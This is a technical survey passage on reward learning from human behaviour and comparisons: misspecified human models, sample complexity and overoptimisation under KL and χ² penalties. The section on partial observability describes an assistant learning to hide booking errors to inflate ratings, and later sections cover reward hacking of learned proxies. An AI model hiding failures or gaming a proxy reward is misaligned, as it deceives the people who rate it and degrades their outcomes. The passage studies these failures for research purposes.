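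The assistant could also ask Ruth whether the doughnuts are a mistake, but her answer is another piece of behaviour. The anti-rational Ruth, who gets everything backwards, would give the same answer, so the assistant has to assume that people's statements about their mistakes are roughly true. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, but it has known exceptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook their own biases, and that the order of questions can change what they say about their values.

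### The cost of a slightly wrong model

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one pessimistic and one optimistic theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In both, the learner picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the ones the model assumes.

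The pessimistic theorem applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how much to spend on dinner. Suppose the assistant sees one bill and infers from its model that Ruth is frugal. Suppose also that the true model differs only in that an extravagant Ruth would be especially likely to spend within a tiny fraction of a cent of that amount. This range is so narrow that the difference hardly affects her behaviour overall, but under the true model, the bill is strong evidence that she is extravagant.

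For any set of observations and any limit on the model's error, Hong and colleagues construct a true model within that limit for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's oddities would have to fall on exactly the actions the learner saw.

The optimistic theorem assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, with curvature at least c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Then

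E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL divergence]

where θ̃ is the inferred reward and θ* is what the correct model would infer. The average on the right covers only the states the person visits, under her true reward. The bound is linear in the squared error, so the model has to become 100 times more accurate to make the bound on the unsquared error ten times smaller.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for particular biases, though these bounds can be very loose. Suppose there are five actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.89. The bound is then about 9, while a model in which Ruth chooses uniformly at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

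Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the person. They then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they reached pads off to one side. A learner that assumed nearly perfect play therefore inferred the wrong location for the pad, but its estimate steadily improved as its model of the players became more accurate.

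In every experiment, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the pad. Real rewards have many unknown parts, which can offset each other in ways that behaviour doesn't reveal. The theorems exclude this possibility by assuming that the data determine a single best reward.

### Why small errors can matter so much

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, drop that assumption. They also measure error differently. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are numerically close but lead to opposite choices, so they compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are opposite, and most pairs have a distance near 0.5. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, relative to the difference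 between the best and worst policies.

Some mistakes in the model are harmless by this measure. If the assistant is wrong about how noisy Ruth's choices are, it gets the scale of her rewards wrong but still ranks all policies correctly. More generally, when the assistant uses a standard noisy-choice model, the error is guaranteed to stay small if and only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with nearly the same wants. The model of a perfectly rational person can't guarantee a small error even when it is correct, because many different rewards have the same best policy.

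A small error in the discount factor can lead an assistant to choose the wrong action. Suppose Ruth can go straight home or stop at the market on the way. Her behaviour shows that stopping is worth 10 less to her than going straight home, and the assistant assumes that her discount factor is 0.9. A reward of −10 for going to the market explains this. So does a reward of −1,810 for going there and 2,000 for leaving, because −1,810 + 0.9 × 2,000 = −10. But if her discount factor is really 0.91, the second reward function makes stopping worth −1,810 + 0.91 × 2,000 = 10, and the assistant would then send her to the market.

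Skalse and Abate prove that this problem exists for any error in the discount factor, however small, in any environment where actions make a difference. It affects every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all the standard ones. The learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

The example needs large rewards that almost cancel out. If the assistant knew that no reward exceeded 100, a discount error of 0.01 could change the value of stopping by at most 1, which is too little to reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is within the limits. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all rewards, but it doesn't imply that a typical learner will make such a mistake.

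Errors about where actions lead can cause trouble even with small rewards. In a version of one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person walks on ice, and a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives her 1 for each of these moves. Another gives her −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so she behaves the same under either. But an assistant that plans for firm ground, where every step goes straight, would go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

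Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a small error if the person's choice probabilities can differ slightly from the predicted ones. If Ruth likes the bistro 0.01 more than the noodle bar, she picks it 50.25% of the time, and if she likes it 0.01 less, 49.75%. A tiny error in these probabilities can therefore reverse her apparent preference. She would hardly mind getting the wrong restaurant, but their measure of regret doesn't reflect this because it is relative to the difference between the best and worst policies, however small.

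The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues find that better models lead to better rewards when there are few unknowns and behaviour can determine them. Skalse and Abate show that this is not guaranteed when any reward is possible. They also report experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, in which wrong models caused large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

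### Uncertain, inattentive and inexperienced people

Some kinds of imperfect choice make wants easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who make yes/no decisions without knowing the outcome. Suppose Ruth takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least c. The threshold c reflects how much she minds getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella she doesn't need. If the forecast were always 0% or 100%, she would always choose correctly, and her choices would reveal nothing about c.

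If the forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, after about 370 days the learner can be 95% sure it has seen her decide on a forecast within one percentage point of c on each side. If only one day in ten has an uncertain forecast, this takes about 3,700 days. Laidlaw and Russell show that decisions made under uncertainty can even reveal the exact preferences of some people who decide suboptimally. But the learner still needs to know something about the form of their mistakes, because it can't tell wants from mistaken beliefs by choices alone.

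People also overlook options. If Ruth never noticed that the bistro had opened, her dinners at the noodle bar are no evidence that she prefers it to the bistro. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 finding by Freedman and colleagues that being wrong about which options a person was choosing between can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference. The noisy-choice model can't correct for this by assuming more noise, because Ruth would miss the bistro every time, not just occasionally.

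A newcomer to a city makes another kind of mistake. Her early choices depend on what she likes and on what she has not yet discovered. Hong and colleagues simulated inexperienced players of Lunar Lander by stopping a learning algorithm at various points before it had mastered the game. The error in the inferred reward was smaller when the simulated player was closer to full training. However, each simulated player had a fixed policy, whereas someone who is still exploring may choose a restaurant because she knows nothing about it, and her choices will change as she learns.

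### Judges who see only part of what happened

A person who judges an AI system's work may not see everything it did. Suppose Ruth's assistant has two ways of booking dinner. The careful way succeeds 80% of the time and shows her an error message when it fails. The quick way succeeds 60% of the time and hides the errors. A successful booking is worth 10 to her and a failed one is worth nothing. She doesn't know that the assistant can hide errors, so when she sees no message, she thinks there is a 90% chance the booking succeeded and rates it 9.

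| Method | True average value | Ruth's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 7.2 |
| Quick | 6 | 9 |

If the assistant learns from Ruth's ratings as though she saw everything, it will choose the quick way. Her reasoning is sound, given what she sees and believes. The assistant models her wrongly because it assumes she rates what happened, when she rates what she thinks happened.

Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. For any policy, the average rating equals the true value, plus the person's average overestimate of outcomes, minus her average underestimate. So if the highest-rated policy is worse than the truly best one, it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", as when the assistant hides its errors. They call the decrease in underestimation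 "overjustification" when the policy sacrifices real value to make its good work more visible, as an assistant would if it kept interrupting Ruth at work to prove that it had booked a table.

A learner that knows what Ruth can see and what she believes can correct for some of this. It could treat her rating of 9 as a statement about bookings without error messages and work out for itself how often such bookings succeed. But if two outcomes always look the same to her, the learner can't learn from her ratings, however many she gives, which she would prefer if she could tell them apart.

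### Feedback that is wrong in some cases

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how many comparisons a learner needs when people's answers are unreliable in a fraction α of cases. There are two candidate reward functions, which differ only in these hard cases. In them, each answer favours the truly better option with probability ½ + ε if one candidate is true and ½ − ε if the other is. In all other cases, answers are coin flips. Let G be the average value at stake in the hard cases. The lower bound on the learner's expected loss after n comparisons, for whichever candidate is worse for it, is

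(G/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

For small ε, κ is about 8ε². The upper bound applies if the learner has a flag that identifies the hard cases. The learner can then get the loss down to η with about ln(G/η)/(2αε²) comparisons.

Suppose 5% of cases are hard, ε is 0.1 and the learner may lose at most 1% of G. The lower bound is then 794 comparisons and the upper bound is about 4,600. Both grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), so the lower bound doesn't show that a learner without the flag needs exponentially many comparisons. The exponential in the formula describes how quickly the minimum loss can shrink. With the flag, the learner needs answers in only about 230 cases. It has to look through about 4,600 cases to find them, though, and the upper bound counts them all.

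A more serious problem is that no number of comparisons can distinguish the two candidates, even if the learner knows which cases are hard. Suppose that in the hard cases Ruth prefers either fish or steak. She will say "fish" 60% of the time if she prefers fish and answers correctly 60% of the time, but also if she prefers steak and answers correctly only 40% of the time. Her answers have the same distribution either way, so they can't show which she prefers.

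This doesn't show up in the proofs because they assume each answer shows whether Ruth was right, which the learner can't see. Both bounds hold if the learner knows whether her answers tend to be right, for instance if they are right 60% of the time under both candidates. But then her feedback is only noisy, and the learner can overcome the noise by asking often enough. If it doesn't know, it faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, because it can't tell a Ruth who likes fish and is usually right from a double who likes steak and is usually wrong.

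Gaikwad suggests estimating the bias by checking some of the flagged answers against more reliable judgements. With only two candidates, one reliable judgement in a hard case where they differ would show which is right, even though thousands of Ruth's ordinary answers could not.

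## How many noisy comparisons a reward model needs

Companies that fit reward models usually assume that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which case enough comparisons will average out the mistakes. How many comparisons they need depends on how many unknown parameters describe the reward, how large the rewards are and which replies people have compared.

### Fitting a linear reward

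In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that a reply's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights θ. In practice, the features come from a language model with its last layer removed. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3 as typical values of d.

Let xᵢ be the difference between the features of the two replies in comparison i. The difference in reward is then θ·xᵢ, and finding the weights that make the answers most probable is an ordinary logistic regression. If the comparisons involve enough different features, the estimated weights θ̂ satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

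√( (1/n) Σ [(θ̂ − θ)·xᵢ]² ) ≤ (C/α) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, and α shrinks as the rewards get larger. The left side is the typical error in the estimated reward difference, averaged over the pairs that people compared.

With 4,096 features, √(d/n) falls to 0.1 after about 410,000 comparisons. But if most pairs are nearly tied, the typical error under standard logistic regression theory is about 2√(d/n), so reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 1.6 million comparisons. These figures are only a rough guide to real reward models, because companies usually train the features as well as the weights.

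People can also rank several replies at once. To train InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI split each ranking of K replies into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treated the pairs as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking makes better use of a large dataset.

### Coverage and pessimism

The error bound covers only the kinds of pairs that people compared, and the reply with the highest estimated reward may be one they rarely saw. Suppose the bistro is worth 1 to Ruth, and the noodle bar and the grill are worth 0. She compares the bistro with the noodle bar thousands of times, but with the grill only once. There is a 27% chance that she picks the grill by mistake. If she does, the weights that best fit her answers give the grill the highest reward the model allows, so an assistant that books the restaurant with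 the highest estimated reward will book the grill. Its average loss is 0.27, however often she compares the bistro with the noodle bar.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with linear rewards. In their four-option example, choosing the option with the highest estimated reward gives, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than the best option, for any number of comparisons above one.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means the assistant keeps every set of weights reasonably consistent with the answers, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. Since comparisons reveal only differences, it measures these values relative to a reference option, preferably one that appears often in the data. In the example, the reference is the bistro. One comparison can't rule out that the grill is much worse, so the assistant books the bistro.

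The pessimistic policy's loss is at most the error bound above multiplied by a coverage factor, which is larger when the comparisons reveal less about the best policy's value. If the grill were the best restaurant and appeared in a fraction q of the comparisons, all against the bistro, this factor would be 1/√q. At q = 1%, the guarantee is no better than if the assistant had only that 1% of the data. If the grill appeared in only one of the n comparisons, the factor would be √n and the bound would not shrink as n grew. Pessimism protects Ruth from a bad restaurant that looks good by chance, but it doesn't help the assistant find a good one that she has rarely judged.

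For a given coverage factor Λ, no method can guarantee a loss below some constant times Λ√(d/n), so pessimism is optimal up to a factor that depends on the size of the rewards. Exact pessimism is impractical for large neural networks. Companies instead penalize the chatbot for differing from the model they started with, which keeps its replies similar to those that people compared. Zhu and colleagues see their theorem as a justification for this penalty.

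### Why large rewards are expensive

The number α is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward the model allows. It is 1/4 when that maximum is 0 and about 1/22,000 when it is 10. Because the error bound contains 1/α, the number of comparisons required by the bound grows like 1/α², which is exponential in the maximum reward.

Part of this reflects a real difficulty in telling large differences apart. If one reply is better than another by 10, people choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons; if it is better by 11, about once in 60,000. Telling these cases apart with 95% confidence takes about 400,000 comparisons of the same pair, while telling a difference of 0 from a difference of 1 takes about 45.

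The assistant can often reduce the number of answers it needs by choosing which replies people compare. Suppose replies A, B and C have rewards of 11, 10 and 0. Learning whether A or B is better takes a few dozen answers if people compare them directly, but hundreds of thousands if people compare each only with C.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe two results from 2025 on gathering comparisons during training. In the first, by Cen and colleagues, each round draws two replies from the current policy, asks someone to compare them and updates the policy. The update favours rewards that promise a large improvement over a fixed policy, so that the learner tries replies that might be good. After T rounds with d features, the total regret is at most on the order of

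exp(2R_max + R_max/β) · √(κdT)

where R_max limits the size of the rewards, β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model and κ measures how much the fixed policy differs from that model. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is already about 163,000.

Li and Yan removed the exponential factor with two changes. They measure improvement relative to the current policy instead of a fixed one, and they draw one reply from the current policy and the other from the previous version. Roughly, this shifts the questions from comparing A with C to comparing A with B. Their method's regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), slightly faster than √T, and depends only polynomially on the other quantities. The growth is about T^0.52 for β = 0.1 and T^0.67 for β = 1. Their theorem covers a finite list of separate options, not rewards that are weighted sums of features.

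### Turning comparisons into rewards

If people judge behaviour over many steps, the learner also has to explore. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that it can use almost any existing reinforcement learning algorithm, with a small program between the algorithm and the person. The program keeps a set of reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for some behaviour, the program checks whether these functions roughly agree about it. If they do, the program returns the reward they agree on, without a new comparison. If they don't, the person compares the behaviour with a fixed example many times, and the program converts the share of wins into a reward.

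The algorithm needs no more experience of the environment than if it could observe the rewards. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how complex the reward function is, not on how long the algorithm trains. For S states, A actions, H steps and an error of ε, that number is at most on the order of H²S²A²/(α²ε²). With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, this is 2.5 billion before dividing by α². The bound is probably loose here, since only 500 state-action pairs need a reward, and estimating each one separately would take on the order of 5 million comparisons, also before dividing by α².

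The slope α matters here too. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and people compare whole episodes of 10 steps, the totals can differ by 10 and α can be as low as 1/22,000. Wang and colleagues also prove that a learner that doesn't know how reward differences translate into probabilities can be unable to determine the best policy, even with only two candidate relationships.

### Which rewards are learnable at all

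In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) drop the assumption of linear rewards and ask which sets of possible reward functions a learner can handle. They make the rewards binary, so each reply is either good or bad. A reference model produces k replies to a new prompt, and the learner has to pick a good one. It trains on earlier prompts for which someone has labelled every reply.

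The number of noisy comparisons a reward model needs depends on the alignment dimension. This is the size of the largest set of reply pairs where, whichever reply we pick from each pair, some possible reward function makes all the picked replies good and all the others bad. The two replies in each pair answer the same prompt.

Suppose one prompt asks for a main course for Ruth, and the possible replies are fish and steak. Another asks for a wine, and the possible replies are white and red. If her taste in food reveals nothing about her taste in wine, all four combinations of one good dish and one good wine are possible, and the alignment dimension is 2. If white is good exactly when fish is, and red exactly when steak is, only two combinations are possible, and the dimension is 1.

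Hanneke and colleagues prove that a set of reward functions is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. To show that a finite dimension is enough, they train a program to spot the good reply in a pair of one good and one bad reply. For a new prompt, the program compares every pair of the k replies, and the learner picks the reply with the most wins. If B of the replies are bad and the program judges every mixed pair correctly, each good reply wins at least B times, while each bad reply wins at most B − 1 times because it can beat only other bad ones.

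If the reference model gives a good reply at least 30% of the time and the learner is allowed to fail 5% of the time, 13 replies per prompt are enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner then needs on the order of 3,400 × (D + 3) training prompts for 95% confidence, where D is the alignment dimension.

The proof of the other direction uses many pairs that can vary independently, with a coin flip deciding which reply in each pair is good. With m training prompts and k replies to each, the learner sees replies from at most mk pairs. If there are at least 4mk² pairs, the chance that all k replies to the next prompt come from unseen pairs is at least 3/4, and in that case the learner has to guess. If the dimension is infinite, there are enough pairs for this argument to hold for any amount of training data.

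The alignment dimension can be small even when nobody could learn the reward function. Suppose every prompt has two possible replies. The first is always good, and the second is good on some prompts and bad on others, with no pattern. No finite amount of data is enough to tell whether the second reply to a new prompt is good. The alignment dimension is still 0, because the learner can pick the first reply whenever the reference model produces it. If all k replies from the model are the second one, that reply is very probably good, because at least one of the k almost certainly is.

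Pessimism doesn't always work in this setting. Suppose the two replies swap roles on one unknown prompt. For any new prompt, neither reply is good under every remaining reward function, so a learner that requires a guaranteed good reply can't choose. The dimension is only 1, and the tournament method still succeeds.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the set, that the marks contain no errors and that the reference model has at least some fixed chance of a good reply to almost every prompt. It sets no limit on computing time. These assumptions suit mathematics or programming tasks, where a computer can check each answer, better than matters of taste. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the case where people give comparisons based on rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1.

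### Choosing which replies to compare

Many methods for choosing comparisons are designed to reduce the overall uncertainty about the weights. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes questions if the goal is to predict which reply wins each comparison. Suppose the data put the reward difference between 1 and 5 for one pair of replies and between −0.5 and 0.7 for another. The first range is wider, but the winner is already clear because the whole range is above zero, so the next question should be about the second pair.

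Their rule therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its reward difference, which gives priority to near-ties. They prove that the number of labels needed adapts to how close the pairs really are, and that the main term in this number is within a constant factor of the best possible if the rewards are bounded. On real and simulated data, their methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones.

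Using many comparisons to settle near-ties may be worthwhile for a reward model that has to rank every reply correctly, but hardly for choosing one good dinner. When two options differ by 0.1, it takes about 1,100 direct comparisons to identify the better one with 95% confidence, and choosing the worse one loses only 0.1.

Another common method is best-of-N sampling. A model writes N replies, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with either the worst or a random one of the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such data if the judge makes no mistakes. In the simplest version, the rejected reply comes from a separate draw. When no single reply is very likely, the learned reward is then, up to a constant,

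(N − 1) · log F

where F is the fraction of the model's replies that are no better than this one. This ranks the replies correctly but ignores how much better one is than another. A reply at the 90th percentile scores 0.69 more than one at the 45th when N = 2 and 4.9 more when N = 8, whether the real difference is trivial or enormous.

When both replies come from the same N, the better one always wins, so the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold. A reward model with no limit on its scores could keep improving its fit by increasing the differences between them. With a limit, the learned differences approach those of the simpler version as N grows.

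A larger N makes the learned differences larger, so they are easier to detect with few labels. But it also means weaker replies are rarely compared with each other. Both replies come from the bottom half in a quarter of comparisons when N = 2, and in one of 256 when N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when generating replies takes most of the resources.

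Some datasets contain numerical scores instead of choices. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting the scores directly with fitting the differences between scores for the same prompt. Taking differences removes any tendency to score all replies to some prompts higher, which can distort a direct fit's estimates of quality. But if that tendency is weak, the direct fit can be more accurate, because taking differences can increase the effect of random errors.

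### If the model is slightly wrong

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that even a tiny error in the Bradley–Terry model greatly increases the number of comparisons needed to rank items. According to Guo, ranking n items whose rewards differ by at least Δ takes about n log n/Δ² comparisons of random pairs if the model is exactly right, but about n²/η² if the true probabilities differ from the model's by up to η, however small η is.

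This can't be true for very small η. With 100 items and Δ = 0.05, the first formula gives about 184,000 comparisons. If η is 10⁻⁸, the chance that the departure changes any of those answers is below 0.2%, so a method that works for the exact model will work almost as well. The second formula still requires 10²⁰ comparisons.

It also fails once η exceeds about Δ/2, because the departures can then make the answers look the same whichever of two neighbouring items is better. In the worst case, no number of comparisons is enough.

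Between these extremes, a small departure may still require many more comparisons. In Guo's simulations, η = 0.01 raised the number of comparisons from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500. With the departure, five times as many items needed about 25 times as many comparisons, which matches growth in n². But for 100 items, n²/η² is 100 million, far more than the 15,329 in the simulation, so the simulation doesn't support the formula as a whole. Guo also notes that a learner that chooses which pairs to compare can again need only on the order of n log n comparisons.

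### Labels from people who disagree

Guo takes published rates of annotator disagreement as evidence that η is between 0.06 and 0.14. Disagreement alone doesn't show this, since the Bradley–Terry model itself predicts that people will often disagree about close pairs. More seriously, pooling answers can hide why annotators disagree.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users rank three styles of reply as formal, neutral, casual, and the other half rank them casual, neutral, formal. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about style and everyone picked at random. A reward model gives all three styles the same score in both cases, and no number of pooled comparisons can distinguish users who disagree about style from users who don't care about it.

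Pooling users' comparisons can also reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of users rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

This happens because the best-fitting rewards make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that reward learning from pooled answers ranks replies this way whenever every pair is equally common. This amounts to the Borda count, a voting method that ranks candidates by the total number of rivals they beat across all voters. The result depends on which pairs the company includes.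 If people had compared only A with B, A would have won.

More informative questions can reveal some of what pooling hides. If the chatbot's users choose their favourite of the three styles, nobody picks neutral if they form two opposed groups, but a third of them pick it if everyone chooses at random. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins proved in 2018 that when two equally large groups each have their own Bradley–Terry-style rewards, choices from pairs alone can't always identify both sets of rewards, but choices from pairs and triples can.

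Recording who gave each answer also helps. In the divided population, anyone who prefers formal to neutral also prefers neutral to casual, whereas when people choose at random, one answer doesn't predict the next. Two linked comparisons from each person are therefore enough to distinguish a divided population from random choice.

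## Why a reward that is accurate on its data can still produce bad behaviour

The bounds in the previous section limit a reward model's average error on the kinds of outputs that people compared. Training a policy on the reward then shifts it towards outputs with high scores, some of which score highly only because of errors in the reward model. If such outputs are rare in the original data, these errors barely affect the average.

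A learned reward can have a low expected error on its data even though a policy that is optimal for it has high regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low error rules it out if the data can include every action in every state.

For a single choice, a reward with a small average error can still be badly wrong about a rare option. Suppose the rarest option makes up a fraction p of the data and the average error is ε. The errors on any two options then add up to at most ε/p, so choosing the option with the highest score loses at most ε/p. With 20 equally common restaurants, an average error of 0.005 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. A chatbot would need a far smaller error for the same guarantee. Even if each word of a 100-word reply were one of only two equally likely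 words, the reply would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the average error would have to be about 10⁻³¹.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some terrible behaviour makes up less than 1% of the data, a reward model can give it a perfect score and still have an average error below 0.01. This result is about the worst reward model with a given error, and the one a company trains may be much better.

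*STARC* (2023), by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, showed that distances between reward functions, like the one Skalse and Abate used, put an upper limit on regret. But calculating such a distance requires the true reward, which is usually available only in simulations.

### One bad plan in a thousand

Suppose Ruth's assistant drafts plans for a week of dinners, and the plans' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One plan in 1,000 is worthless because it books restaurants that have closed. The reward model has only their glowing old reviews as data, so it gives that plan a score of 1. It scores every other plan exactly right, so it ranks two random plans correctly 99.8% of the time.

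The assistant drafts N plans and chooses the one with the highest score:

| Plans drafted | Chance of choosing a worthless plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The true value peaks at 31 drafts. With more than about 690 drafts, Ruth would do better with the first plan the assistant wrote. She can't detect this decline from the score, because it keeps rising throughout.

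Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the risk from choosing the best of N outputs can grow like √(N·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original model's outputs. If a good policy relies on outputs that the original model produces once in C attempts, the reward model can misjudge them by √(C·ε²) and still have an average squared error of ε². No method can guarantee a loss below a quarter of that misjudgement. In the example, ε² is 0.001, so when C is 1,000, no method can guarantee a loss below 0.25.

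### What a penalty for straying changes

Companies usually penalize a policy for its KL divergence from the starting model. The policy that best balances score against penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, about 1% of the assistant's plans would be worthless, and the average true value of all its plans would be about 0.89.

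This works because the reward model overrates the worthless plans by only 1. If it gave them a score of 2, the same penalty would leave 99.5% of the plans worthless, because the probability of choosing a plan grows exponentially with its score.

A penalty based on the χ² divergence is safer here because the multiplying factor grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold. Worthless plans with a score of 2 would make up 1.4% of the total when β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues show that a well-tuned χ² penalty achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, while a KL penalty can fall short of it for every β. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of choosing the best of N answers fell once N was large, but the accuracy of their χ² method levelled off.

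Neither penalty distinguishes a rare good output from a rare bad one. Fluri and colleagues prove that, even with the penalties used in RLHF, a reward that is accurate on its data can still produce bad behaviour.

A theorem in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose a proxy, meaning any reward that stands in for the true one, has a correlation of r with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. If we measure gains in standard deviations,

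true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the starting policy's. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, any proxy gain above 0.44 guarantees a real improvement. For a policy that always produces an output the starting policy produces once in 1,000 attempts, χ² is 999 and the proxy gain would have to exceed 13.8.

For behaviour over time, the penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions hardly changed, but the patient's blood sugar would drift far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions brought no improvement over the starting policy. Penalizing differences in how often the policy reached each state and took each action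 there raised the true reward from −72,600 to −47,600, whereas training without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the experimenters could identify only because they knew the true reward.

KL penalties fail worst when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². Raising the frequency of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 20 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.08. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs adds as much, with a divergence of only 0.00015.

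If the true reward has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward. Capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case, and replacing KL with a Rényi divergence also prevents it under somewhat weaker conditions on the tails, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026).

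### Proxies that can't be gamed

A proxy needs no penalty if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning just the attic, worth 1, over cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policy is deterministic, meaning that it either always cleans a given room or never does.

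But if the robot can also act at random, the second proxy fails too. It ranks cleaning the attic with probability 0.6 above always cleaning the kitchen, although the latter has a higher true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

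The proof is easiest if the robot can choose a policy by coin flip at the start and then stick to it. Some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. For any third policy, some biased coin flip between these two has the same value under the true reward, and some biased coin flip has the same value under the proxy. If the two coins have different biases, a coin with a bias halfway between them is better than the third policy under one reward and worse under the other. So the biases must match, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

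This definition is very strict, because a proxy is hackable if it reverses the true order of just one pair of policies, even if training would never find them. If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave out something people care about. In its example, a website's value is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Limited resources keep the sum of the squares of these four numbers at or below 100. If the first two start at 3 and the last two at 6.4, the total value is 18.8. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality first raises the total value to 20, when all four numbers are 5. If no number can fall below zero, the system ends with the first two at 7.1 and the others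 at zero, for a total value of 14.1.

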